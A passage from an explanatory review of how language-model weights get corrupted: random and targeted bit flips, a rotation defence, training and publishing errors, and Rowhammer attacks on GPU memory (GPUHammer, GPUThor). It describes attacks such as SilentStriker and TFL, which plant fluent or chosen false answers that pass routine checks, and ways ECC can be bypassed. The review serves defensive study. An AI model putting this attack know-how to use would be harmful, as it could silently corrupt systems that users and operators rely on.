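The formula assumes that every bit is equally likely to flip, that flips are independent, that one critical flip is enough to break the model, and that all other flips are harmless, however many there are. The last assumption fails in the first row, where 9 billion flips is more than one per parameter and would include over 500 million top exponent bits. No model could be expected to survive that, so the row only shows how rarely random flips would hit ten particular bits.

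### Why bit position matters more than the number of flips

The right value of K depends mostly on what a flip does to the stored number. The table shows all 16 possible flips of a BF16 weight of 0.02.

| Bits | How many | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mantissa | 7 | 0.016 to 0.028 |
| Sign | 1 | −0.02 |
| Lowest three exponent bits | 3 | 0.01, 0.08 or 0.32 |
| Next four exponent bits | 4 | less than 0.0001 |
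| Top exponent bit | 1 | about 6.8 × 10^36 |

Fifteen of the 16 flips change the weight by 0.3 or less. The average change over all 16 is about 4 × 10^35 because of the one remaining flip. If a million different weights each had one mantissa bit flipped, every weight would stay within 50% of its old value, but flipping a top exponent bit in a single weight can make it large enough to overwhelm everything else the layer computes.

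As a comparison for their targeted sign flips, Galil and colleagues flipped up to 100,000 randomly chosen sign bits in image classifiers. Many of the networks showed no consistent loss of accuracy, but 16 lost at least half of theirs. Flipping 100,000 sign bits changes about 3% of the weights in MobileNet-V2 and 0.4% of those in ResNet-50.

A network can pass a test of random sign flips and still have critical sign bits. In ResNet-50, flipping one chosen sign bit removed 99.4% of the accuracy. If ten of the network's 25 million sign bits were that harmful, 100,000 random sign flips would hit at least one only about 4% of the time.

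Random sign flips seemed to do somewhat more harm in language models. Galil and colleagues flipped signs at random in the first five layers of three models and tested them on 50 mathematics questions.

| Model | Random sign flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27 | 78% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 86% | 80% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 100 | 94% | 92% |

They suggest that small errors build up as a model generates text. That is plausible, but the losses amount to four, three and one questions, so chance could explain some of them.

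Flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight did much more harm than any of these sets of sign flips. When Galil and colleagues did this to Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was left with 6% accuracy, or three correct answers out of 50. A fully random flip in a BF16 model would hit a top exponent bit 6.25% of the time. We can't tell from a single result what share of top exponent bits are critical, but it would be very surprising if only ten were.

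Earlier work on training reached a similar conclusion. Researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and three partner institutions used a tool that flips bits in checkpoints saved as HDF5, a common file format for scientific data. The tool changes only the file, so it works with any framework that can write HDF5. The researchers tested three models and three frameworks on the Summit supercomputer. The models were "extremely resilient" unless a flip hit a crucial bit of the floating-point format, presumably the top exponent bit.

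Training may also hide some of the damage. A network that resumes training from a slightly damaged checkpoint keeps adjusting its weights, so it can correct small errors. A weight of 10^36 is harder to recover from because it can turn the loss and its gradients into infinities or NaN before training can correct it.

### Tracing a collapse to one bit

Quantised weights have no exponent bits, yet random flips can still ruin a quantised model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, at a rate of three bits in every 10,000. The model kept working in most of their 100 random trials, but in about 5% its perplexity jumped, in one case from about 30 to 1,808.

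To find the cause, they ran a binary search on the two worst trials. This method applies half of the flips, checks whether the model still collapses, and repeats with the half responsible. For 300,000 flips, it takes about 18 rounds. The search found a different bit in each trial, but both were in the same row of weights in an early feed-forward layer.

All the weights in that row multiply input 706, which has a magnitude of about 6, whereas most other inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2. As with the inputs to super weights, a large input magnifies any change to the weights it multiplies. The same flip therefore does about 30 times more harm in this row than in an ordinary one, at every token.

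Liu and Chen then ran 2,000 trials on each of three models at the same flip rate, and counted a trial as a failure if perplexity rose above 100. The last column of the table is an estimate from the probability model. If each bit flips with probability r and flipping any of K critical bits causes a failure, the failure rate is 1 − (1 − r)^K, which can be solved for K.

| Model | Failed trials | Worst perplexity | Estimated critical bits |
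|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 5.35% | 7,616 | about 180 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 237 | about 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.15% | 280,000 | about 110 |

Each of Liu and Chen's trials included a huge number of flips, so their failure rate can't be the chance that a single random flip makes the model unusable, although they describe it that way. That would mean about one flip in 20 ruins OPT-125M. At 8 bits per weight, their bit-flip rate gives about 300,000 flips per trial in OPT-125M and about 17 million in Qwen2.5-7B. If the estimates in the table are roughly correct, the chance that one random flip ruins the model is about one in 5 million for OPT-125M and one in 500 million for Qwen2.5-7B.

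These estimates assume that each failure comes from one critical bit, not an accumulation of small errors. The binary search supports this for OPT-125M. Liu and Chen also confirmed in two larger models that a single flip is enough. Flipping the top bit of one attention weight in Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity from 5.03 to 19,456, and flipping a bit in one feed-forward weight in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity from 5.41 to 344,064.

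The averages from these trials are misleading. The mean perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B was 375, although about 97% of trials stayed below 100. The worst trial alone contributed about 140 of the 375.

### Spreading a large input over many weights

If a flip is dangerous because its weight multiplies a very large input, one remedy is to divide that input among many weights. Liu and Chen do this with a rotation. A rotation matrix Q has the property that Q times its transpose Qᵀ is the identity matrix, so it can go into the middle of a layer's calculation without changing the result:

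XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Here X holds the layer's inputs, and W holds its weights. The rotated weights QᵀW replace the original ones in storage, and the program rotates the inputs each time it runs the layer. A hypothetical unit with four inputs shows the effect.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 6, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | 3, 3.2, 2.8, 3 |
| Weights | 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.4, 0.2 |
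| Output | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Error if one weight rises by 1 | 6, 0.2, −0.2 or 0 | 3, 3.2, 2.8 or 3 |

Before the rotation, the error depends heavily on which of the four weights changes, but afterwards it is about the same for all of them. The squares of the four errors add up to 36.08 in both columns, because a rotation doesn't change the length of a list of numbers. So for a change of fixed size to a random weight, the rotation reduces the worst case but doesn't change the mean squared error. The worst case falls further in a real layer, since an outlier of 6 spread evenly over OPT-125M's 768 inputs would add only about 0.22 to each.

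Liu and Chen first run the model on sample text to find inputs whose peak is far above that of the others in the same layer. They then build a rotation that spreads out only those inputs. (Strictly, each step is a Householder reflection, which mirrors the list instead of turning it but preserves length in the same way.)

With this defence, 2 of the 2,000 trials on OPT-125M failed, down from 107, and none failed on either Qwen model. The worst perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B was 6.8. Zero failures in 2,000 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.15%.

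The defence added at most 0.31% to each model's storage. It increased running time by 9.1% for Llama-2-7B and 19.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The defence does not cover the weights in the normalisation steps, because scaling each number separately and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Liu and Chen call the method lossless, which is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding the rotated weights to 8 bits raised the starting perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 9.06 to 9.19.

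The evidence is weaker for bit flips chosen by an attacker. Liu and Chen ran Rakin's search-based attack on protected and unprotected models and compared the results with RADAR, an older defence. RADAR stores a checksum for each group of weights and sets that group's weights to zero if the checksum no longer matches.

| Model | Flips | Perplexity, unprotected | Perplexity, rotation | Perplexity, RADAR |
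|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50 | 30,100 | 26 | 5,920 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 1.7 billion | 127,000 | 8,640 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50 | 74 million | 11,800 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 480 million | 237 | 5.5 |

Rotation was clearly better in only one of these four comparisons, although Liu and Chen present it as the only reliable defence they tested. RADAR did have more overhead in their implementation, adding 50% to storage and 63% to 84% to running time. Rotating about six times as many inputs reduced Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity after 50 flips to 158. Liu and Chen suggest that this model's large inputs are less extreme than those of Llama-2-7B but more widely spread, so the standard setting misses too many.

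Liu and Chen also report that an attacker would need 17,877 flips to break the protected Llama-2-7B, but their own search broke it with 100. The larger figure is the number of flips needed to reproduce the effect of one particular harmful flip exactly, by altering a whole column of rotated weights. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge that such figures set no lower limit for attacks in general.

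### When the damage is in one block

The probability model assumes scattered errors, but a fault may instead overwrite a contiguous block of the file or of memory. For the same number of corrupted bits, both kinds of error hit the same number of critical bits on average. But the chance of hitting at least one can be very different if the critical bits are close together, as they were in OPT-125M.

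Suppose a file consists of a million equal blocks and all of its 1,000 critical bits are in one of them. Corrupting one random block has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting them. Scattering the same number of flips over the whole file has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting at least one. Block damage would therefore ruin this model less often, but when it did, it would affect many critical bits at once.

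In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight adjacent rows of the down-projection in layer 30 of Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer language model, with random noise. The noise had a spread 200 times that of the matrix's own weights. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 58.5% to 0%. The damaged model lost track of the numbers in the problem, then broke off or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Weaker noise did not break the model.

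Each row of a down-projection produces one entry of the residual stream. The damage therefore put large random values in the same eight entries at every token, and the later layers took those values as input. None of the damaged weights was near the limits of the number format. The largest had a magnitude of 10.1, compared with 0.071 before the damage.

Fan and colleagues then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted. It could run code on the copy's weights and test its edits, but it could not train the copy or read the original weights. After several failed attempts, it compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix, and at most about 162 times the median in the others it checked. It then clipped the weights, reducing any above 15 times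 the median to that limit.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on 200 problems |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
| Only the damaged matrix clipped | 55.0% |
| Damaged matrix and 19 others clipped (the model's own repair) | 33.0% |

Clipping the damaged matrix did not restore the lost information, because the clipped values in the eight rows are uncorrelated with the originals. The noise was so strong that nearly all of them must have ended up at the clipping limit of 0.108, which is larger than any original weight in those rows. The model still answered almost as many problems as before. The size of the wrong values therefore determined whether the model failed, since the number and positions of the wrong weights were the same with and without clipping.

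The repair also worked on tasks that were not used to find it. Across six sets of image questions, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the original model's score. Smaller models in the same family could not repair their own damaged copies. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the copies edited by the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models still scored 0%.

This method relies on the damage standing out. A block of sign flips would leave every magnitude unchanged, so a comparison with the median would not detect them. Clipping can also harm healthy weights. The 27-billion-parameter model's own repair also clipped 19 undamaged matrices from the first 11 layers, and did 22 percentage points worse than clipping the damaged matrix alone. Fan and colleagues don't say which of the clipped weights caused this loss, but super weights usually occur in the down-projections of early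 layers.

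## How do weights get corrupted in practice?

Researchers deliberately caused nearly all the damage described so far. Outside the laboratory, well-documented cases of bad weights include a software bug in the training of the language model BLOOM and a mix-up in the published files of the language model Pythia-2.8B. Attacks that flip bits in a graphics processor's memory can also corrupt weights, but all known examples are laboratory demonstrations.

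A parameter can change at any step between training and use. A graphics processor (GPU) computes it, and a program saves it to disk. Someone may then convert the file to another format and upload it. A user downloads the file and loads it into memory to run the model.

### Training: BLOOM's copies drift apart

*Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes how copies of the same weights in BLOOM differed for at least ten days of training without anyone noticing. Hugging Face trained the 176-billion-parameter model in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split most layers across a group of GPUs. It left the normalisation layers whole because they hold less than 1% of the weights. Each GPU in the group kept its own copy of these layers, and the copies were supposed to stay identical.

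At each training step, the software adjusts each parameter using its gradient, which is the slope of the loss for that parameter. If the gradient is too large, a safeguard called gradient clipping shrinks it first. A bug in the code that updates the parameters applied clipping to the normalisation layers on the first GPU only. If clipping should have reduced a step of 0.003 to 0.001, the first GPU's copy of the weight would move by 0.001 and the other copies by 0.003, and nothing would correct the difference.

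The bug caused no error message, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. Such a fault comes to light only when someone merges the pieces into a single checkpoint and finds several versions of weights that should have only one. BLOOM's developers were lucky to find it earlier, while investigating a different problem. Jiang and colleagues report that detection took ten days and that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more. (Their introduction instead gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair.)

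The bug probably did much less harm than a collapse would. Jiang and colleagues reproduced it in a small language model and found that merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. An increase this small is harder to spot than gibberish output, because nobody knows exactly what a new model's loss should be.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32% of the errors, mathematical operations for 12%, hardware and drivers for 12%, and compilers for 8%. These shares don't show how common each cause is, because the researchers chose well-documented cases, 70 of them from public GitHub reports. The sample therefore excludes undiagnosed hardware faults. Some of the errors did not corrupt the weights. In one, the program enlarged its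 input images by mistake, which mainly slowed training.

### Hardware that gives wrong values without an error

Silent data corruption means that hardware computes or stores a wrong value without reporting an error. For example, a defective processor might occasionally get a multiplication wrong. During training, the wrong product can lead to a wrong gradient and then a wrong update, and the program saves the resulting weight. Error-correcting code (ECC) in memory can't detect this error, because the hardware computes the check bits from the already wrong value. The training loss can stay much the same while the parameters drift from the values healthy hardware would have produced.

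*Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS* (Jeon, 2025) cites figures from Google and Meta on silent data corruption. The team that runs Google's Spanner database, which holds exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), detects and prevents such corruption several times a week. Meta found that tests run during normal operation catch 70% of corruption within 15 days. The remaining 30% shows up only when engineers take machines out of service and stress-test them.

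Given these figures, large training runs probably encounter silent errors, but none of the figures measures how often a wrong value reached a model's weights. Google's figure counts errors caught in a database before they did harm, and Meta's describes how quickly tests find faults. To find the rate for weights, operators would have to trace each fault into the model.

Jeon also cites Bairavasundaram and colleagues, who analysed more than 400,000 instances of corruption on 1.53 million disk drives. Bad blocks tended to occur near each other, so damage on a disk may resemble the overwritten rows in Qwen3.5-27B more than independent flips scattered over a whole file.

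### Saving: what a crash leaves on disk

Large training runs save checkpoints often because their machines fail often, and some of those failures will interrupt a save. According to Meta's figures, a job on 4,000 GPUs fails about every ten hours on average. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 100,000 would fail about every 24 minutes.

The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to write it directly to its final location. A safer way is to write a temporary file, force it onto the disk and then rename it, so that the previous checkpoint stays in place until the new one is complete. Jeon interrupted 430 direct saves on a Mac, and none of the resulting checkpoints was usable.

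That result follows partly from how Jeon defined "usable". A checkpoint consisted of several files, and the program wrote a final record once the others were complete. Jeon counted a checkpoint as usable only if this record was present and correct, and every crash came before the program wrote it. Most of the early crashes did cause real damage, leaving a model file that was too short. But Jeon never interrupted the safe method, which produced the 400 saves that survived, so the experiment doesn't measure how much safer that method is.

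In a second set of tests, which is more informative about silent damage, Jeon saved checkpoints safely, damaged them on purpose and checked whether they still loaded.

| Damage | Files damaged | Files that failed to load |
|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped | 400 | 7 |
| A stretch overwritten with zeros | 400 | 29 |
| End of the file cut off | 400 | 400 |

An interrupted save usually leaves a file that is too short, so the user gets an error. Damage within a complete file mostly goes unnoticed because PyTorch ignores the file's checksums. Real checkpoints might fail to load even less often after a bit flip than Jeon's files did. Jeon's arrays were tiny, with at most 16,384 numbers, and structural information takes up a smaller share of a bigger file.

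Comparing file hashes detected damage in all but one of the 1,200 files. The exception had been partly overwritten with zeros, but its hash had not changed. Presumably the overwritten part already contained only zeros, so the file was never damaged.

### Publishing: Pythia's mislabelled checkpoints

A published file can be intact and still contain the wrong weights. Pythia is a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which published checkpoints from many stages of training so that others could study how models learn. The models come in two versions, a standard one trained on a large text collection called the Pile and a deduplicated one trained on a copy with repeated text removed.

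*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) compared five releases of Pythia 2.8b on Hugging Face and found that many checkpoints didn't match their labels.

| Release | Standard version | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | No noticeable problem | No noticeable problem |
| Third | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from the earlier releases | Same fault |
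| Fourth | All checkpoints are identical, and almost the same as the final deduplicated model | No problem found |
| Fifth, single files | Same fault as the fourth release | No problem found |
| Fifth, split into shards | Each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated one from the same step | No problem found |

In the fifth release, the file format determined which weights a user received. Someone who requested the standard model at step 1,000 would get a nearly finished model from the single file, or the deduplicated model at step 1,000 from the shards. Either would load and run normally, because its weights came from a properly trained network. A researcher who plotted the model's progress from the single files would get a flat line, as if the model were fully trained at step 0.

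Li doesn't identify the cause, but the mistake probably happened during conversion or uploading, because the first two releases are sound and two formats of the same checkpoint contain different weights. Li reports that EleutherAI was fixing the files.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) separately detected the fault while preparing a study of Pythia models at eight stages of training. Xun checked that the weights at each stage had a different hash, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check. Xun notes that checking the file size or loading the model would not have revealed the problem.

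Li's investigation began with a different suspicion, that the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on the standard Pile by mistake. Li repeated the start of its training on both versions of the dataset, and the standard one consistently gave weights slightly closer to the published ones. Li calls this "convincing but not conclusive". If the suspicion is right, the published weights are what training produced and only the description of the training data is wrong, so this would not count as corruption.

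People can also alter a file on purpose, as Agyemang and colleagues did with Apple's on-device models. This requires permission to write to the file, whereas an attack on memory can change weights the attacker has no permission to modify.

### In memory: eight bit flips on one graphics card

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips in which heavy use of some memory cells can flip bits in neighboring cells, even if those bits belong to another user. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They tested four of the card's memory banks, a small part of its 48 gigabytes, and found eight bits they could flip.

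They then used four of these bits to attack five ImageNet classifiers stored in FP16. Each vulnerable memory cell has a fixed position and every FP16 weight takes up two bytes, so a given cell always holds the same bit of any weight stored there. An attacker therefore can't choose which bit of a weight to flip. Two of the four cells held the top exponent bit and two held mantissa bits. The table shows accuracy after one flip of each kind.

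| Classifier | Before | Top exponent bit flipped | Mantissa bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| Inception-V3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy, so one exponent flip left all five classifiers useless. Each result is the worst of 50 attempts, each of which flipped a bit in a different, randomly chosen weight. Far fewer attempts would usually have been enough, since with the exponent flip in the table, the five classifiers lost an average of 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and over 99% after eight.

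The same attack failed on FP32 models because none of the eight vulnerable cells lined up with a top exponent bit. BF16, which many language models use, has its top exponent bit in the same place as FP16, so the flips that broke the classifiers could probably break a language model too. Lin and colleagues didn't test one.

For the attack to work, ECC has to be off, and the attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with both users' data in the same memory bank. The attacker doesn't need administrator rights. The software that assigns memory also has to be predictable enough for the victim's weights to end up on a vulnerable cell. According to Lin and colleagues, two Nvidia features block the attack by keeping users' data apart. One divides the card's memory between users and the other reserves whole GPUs for a single user.

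Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. They suggest that the memory on these cards may be more resistant or that its built-in protections may have blocked the patterns they tried. Testing so few cards doesn't show that a whole product line is safe, but graphics memory is soldered in place, so testing many samples means buying many expensive cards.

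### What error correction can and can't fix

Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn on ECC for the whole system, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a block of memory and detect two. All eight flips in the GPUHammer experiments were single-bit errors, so ECC would have corrected them.

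ECC is off by default on cards such as the A6000 because it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows the card down. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% when running machine-learning models. Some newer GPUs, including the H100 and RTX 5090, have ECC built into the memory chips. Lin and colleagues expect this to hide single flips but warn that several flips close together could get past it.

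This is possible because the hardware locates a wrong bit using a small number of check bits from an error-correcting code. Three wrong bits can produce the same check pattern as a single wrong bit somewhere else. The hardware then flips a correct bit and passes on the wrong data without a warning.

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto, where GPUHammer originated, reported such errors in *GPUThor*. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they found 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, thousands of times the rate in the GPUHammer experiments. In four memory banks on each card, they also counted the errors that ECC can't correct.

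| Wrong bits in one 16-byte block | Cases found | What ECC does | Effect on a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 387 | Detects the error but can't correct it | The program stops |
| 3 | 2 | "Corrects" the wrong bit | The model may use wrong weights without warning |

Both triple-bit errors and 306 of the 387 double-bit errors came from the A5000, so vulnerability varies greatly from card to card.

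The 387 detected errors would interrupt a model's service without changing its answers. The program stops before using the damaged weight, and restarting it loads a fresh copy from the file. Repeated interruptions can still be serious. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026), the attack forced an A6000 with ECC on to reset every two hours, ending everything running on it. Within a day, the card marked itself as needing replacement.

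Only the two silent errors could have changed a model's output, and even those might have been harmless. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, so three wrong bits at random positions would include a top exponent bit only about 18% of the time.

*GPUThor* concludes that attackers can easily bypass defences such as ECC. This seems fair if the attacker wants to take over the machine. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that an ordinary program gained full administrator control of the host computer on all four cards with ECC on. But the conclusion is too strong for attacks that corrupt weights. An attacker has many thousands of usable bits per gigabyte when ECC is off, whereas *GPUThor* reports only two silent errors across 16 memory banks with ECC on, both on the same card.

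Nvidia published a security notice on 21 August, four days before the researchers made their work public. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a bulletin for a network of research computing centres, identifies it as Security Notice 5873. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, Nvidia still recommends ECC but now recommends isolation as well. TechRadar reported that no patch was coming and that the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026.

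### Would an attacker choose the weights?

The attack that Lin and colleagues demonstrated is a risk on shared machines, where customers or coworkers take turns on one GPU. An attacker on such a machine doesn't need physical access. Lin and colleagues note that some large cloud providers let customers turn ECC off. A person who runs a model on their own graphics card, with no one else's programs on it, isn't exposed to this attack.

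The attacks have been demonstrated on only a small range of hardware. TecnoAndroid reports that GPUThor should also work on the A100, and that a repair feature on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs would slow it without stopping it. Cards with ECC inside their memory chips might also be vulnerable if an attacker can cause several flips close together. These are predictions, since the demonstration covered only four other cards.

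No attacker is known to have used Rowhammer outside a laboratory, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. That article appeared before GPUThor, but in September Root (2026) still described this type of attack as "largely theoretical" in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a victim whose model failed after a bit flip might restart it and never learn the cause.

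Someone who can flip bits in GPU memory also has more valuable targets than weights, such as the page tables, which record where each program's data is stored. Changing an entry can give access to other programs' memory. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* describes work by three independent teams in 2026 that gained access to all of the host computer's main memory. An attacker with that access could steal the model, read users' data or replace the weight file. Flipping one bit in a weight only makes the model worse. The owner is likely to notice a collapse and can repair it by reloading the file.

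Weights are still an easier target for an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. A 7-billion-parameter model in FP16 fills 14 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes, and one in every 16 of the model's bits is a top exponent bit. Page tables take up far less space, and an attacker has to change the right entry in the right way. With ECC off, an attempt to reach the page tables could also accidentally change another user's weights.

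## Can a corrupted model pass for a healthy one?

A corrupted model can pass for a healthy one if its outputs look normal and nobody compares them with correct answers or with the original model's outputs. Most of the collapses described so far are easy to notice because the model produces gibberish. But researchers have also produced damaged models that write fluent wrong answers, and others that answer two chosen questions falsely but still do well on many other tasks.

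### Which failures would someone notice?

A crash monitor raises an alarm when a program stops or reports an error. A format check tests whether an answer has the expected form, such as a letter from A to D. People may also read some of the answers, often without knowing the correct ones.

| Failure | Crash monitor | Format check | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers (infinity or NaN) | Only if the program stops | Usually notices | Usually notices |
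| Repeated or meaningless text | Misses it | Usually notices | Notices at once |
| The same answer for every input | Misses it | Misses it if the answer is a permitted one | Notices after several answers |
| Fluent but wrong answers | Misses it | Misses it | Notices only if they know the subject |
| Errors on a few inputs | Misses it | Misses it | Notices only if they see those inputs |

Invalid numbers are the easiest failure to detect automatically, because a program can search the model's logits for them. They sometimes also stop the run. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) tested an attack on three language models with no limit on the size of the changed weights. In all three, the first bit flip caused an error that ended the run, so a crash monitor would have caught it.

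Invalid numbers can also appear in models with uncorrupted weights. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) got them in 10 of 12 runs with an 8-bit floating-point format and classified these as failures of the software that runs the format.

A large shift in one output bias can make a model give the same answer for every input. That answer can pass a format check every time, and a reader who sees only one answer has no reason to be suspicious, but counting the answers across many inputs would reveal the problem. Some systems fail in only one of their outputs. One program, for example, drew an accurate outline around a dog but gave it the wrong label.

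### Fluent answers that are wrong

*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to make language models give wrong answers in readable text. The attack selects bit flips that make the important words of the model's original answers less likely while keeping perplexity low. The table compares it with an earlier attack, GenBFA, when each flips 50 bits in an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

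| Measure | Original | SilentStriker | GenBFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65.7% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions) | 74.8% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Naturalness of GSM8K answers, out of 100 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 19.5 | 60.4 | 550,000 |

The text stayed readable only because part of the attack limits perplexity. When Xu and colleagues removed that part, accuracy fell to 0% and naturalness to 8.5.

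The naturalness score is a weak test of whether a user would notice the corruption. The language model GPT-4o gave the scores under instructions to be as generous as possible and to ignore facts, logic and coherence. Under its scoring rules, a text with clear grammatical errors could still get 60 to 80. Llama-3.1-8B also lost the least naturalness on GSM8K, where the other four models lost between 17 and 30 points.

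Some of the damaged model's sample answers are more convincing than others. When asked for the world's tallest mountain, it replied with a normal sentence naming Mauna Kea in Hawaii. That answer is defensible, since Mauna Kea is taller than Everest when measured from its base on the sea floor. When asked for the boiling point of water, it wrote that it was "hoping for something like 0.7C or 1.2C", which most readers would find odd.

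A short test with known answers would expose this damage. On ten GSM8K questions, the original model would get about seven right, and the damaged one would average fewer than one.

### False answers to two chosen questions

TFL, the attack by Guo and colleagues, is harder to catch with a general test. It is designed to make a model give chosen false answers to two questions without changing its other answers. After the attack, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first president of the United States, and Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador as the highest mountain in the world.

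Guo and colleagues report high accuracy on other tasks after the attack, but don't give the undamaged models' scores. Xu and colleagues tested 8-bit versions of the same three models on the same tasks, so their results can serve as a rough baseline. Each cell of the table shows Xu's score for the undamaged model, followed by Guo's score after the attack. DROP is a reading test.

| Model | Bits flipped | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
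|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 49% → 56% | 66% → 65% | 75% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 68% → 76% | 76% → 81% | 71% → 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 65% → 62% | 83% → 65% | 75% → 52% |

The two groups must have used different settings, since some scores are higher after the attack than before it. Guo and colleagues also switched off the DeepSeek model's step-by-step reasoning, which may explain its lower mathematics score. But all three models scored at least 22 points lower on TriviaQA, the task most like the two attacked questions. The attack therefore seems to have damaged factual recall much more than reading or mathematics.

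The false answer also had to be fairly likely under the model before the attack. With invented names in place of Harrison and Chimborazo, the attack on Qwen3-8B needed 32 flips instead of four and left the model with 60% accuracy on GSM8K instead of 81%.

### Four measures that can disagree

Output divergence is a measured difference between the outputs of the original and the changed model on the same inputs. Two common measures of it are top-answer agreement, which is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer highest, and KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities. If the original model gives answer v the probability p(v) and the changed model gives it q(v), then for one input

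KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is usually averaged over many inputs. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Perplexity and task accuracy score each model separately, perplexity against the actual text and accuracy against the correct answers. Either can reveal damage if someone knows the original model's score.

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, and the correct answers are "no" and "yes", in that order. Copies A and B are damaged versions of the model.

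| | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", first question | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Probability of "yes", second question | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Top-answer agreement with the original | | 50% | 100% |
| Average KL divergence from the original | | 0.0004 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity on the correct answers | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Copy A had lower top-answer agreement than copy B, but copy B's KL divergence was over 500 times as large. Accuracy improved in copy A and stayed the same in copy B, even though B now assigns a much lower probability to a correct answer.

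Such disagreements also occur in real models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressing language models to save memory changed many answers from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. If 50 of 1,000 answers change in each direction, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers are different.

Felicio compared the measures on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. When two copies of the same model were tested on the same text, the one with higher KL divergence nearly always had more changed answers. Across different models and texts, the one with higher KL divergence had fewer changed answers in 11% of comparisons. One reason is that a few tokens can account for most of the average KL divergence, especially in mathematical text, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens.

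Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(v) and q(v), was wrong in only about 1% of these comparisons. Most of the changes Felicio tested were spread over many weights and shifted the logits much as random noise would. This result might not carry over to a flip in a super weight, which may not affect the logits that way.

None of these divergence measures shows how much the changed answers affect accuracy. Felicio compressed Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, by two methods that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One version lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy on GSM8K, while the other gained 4.8.

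### One flipped bit across many inputs

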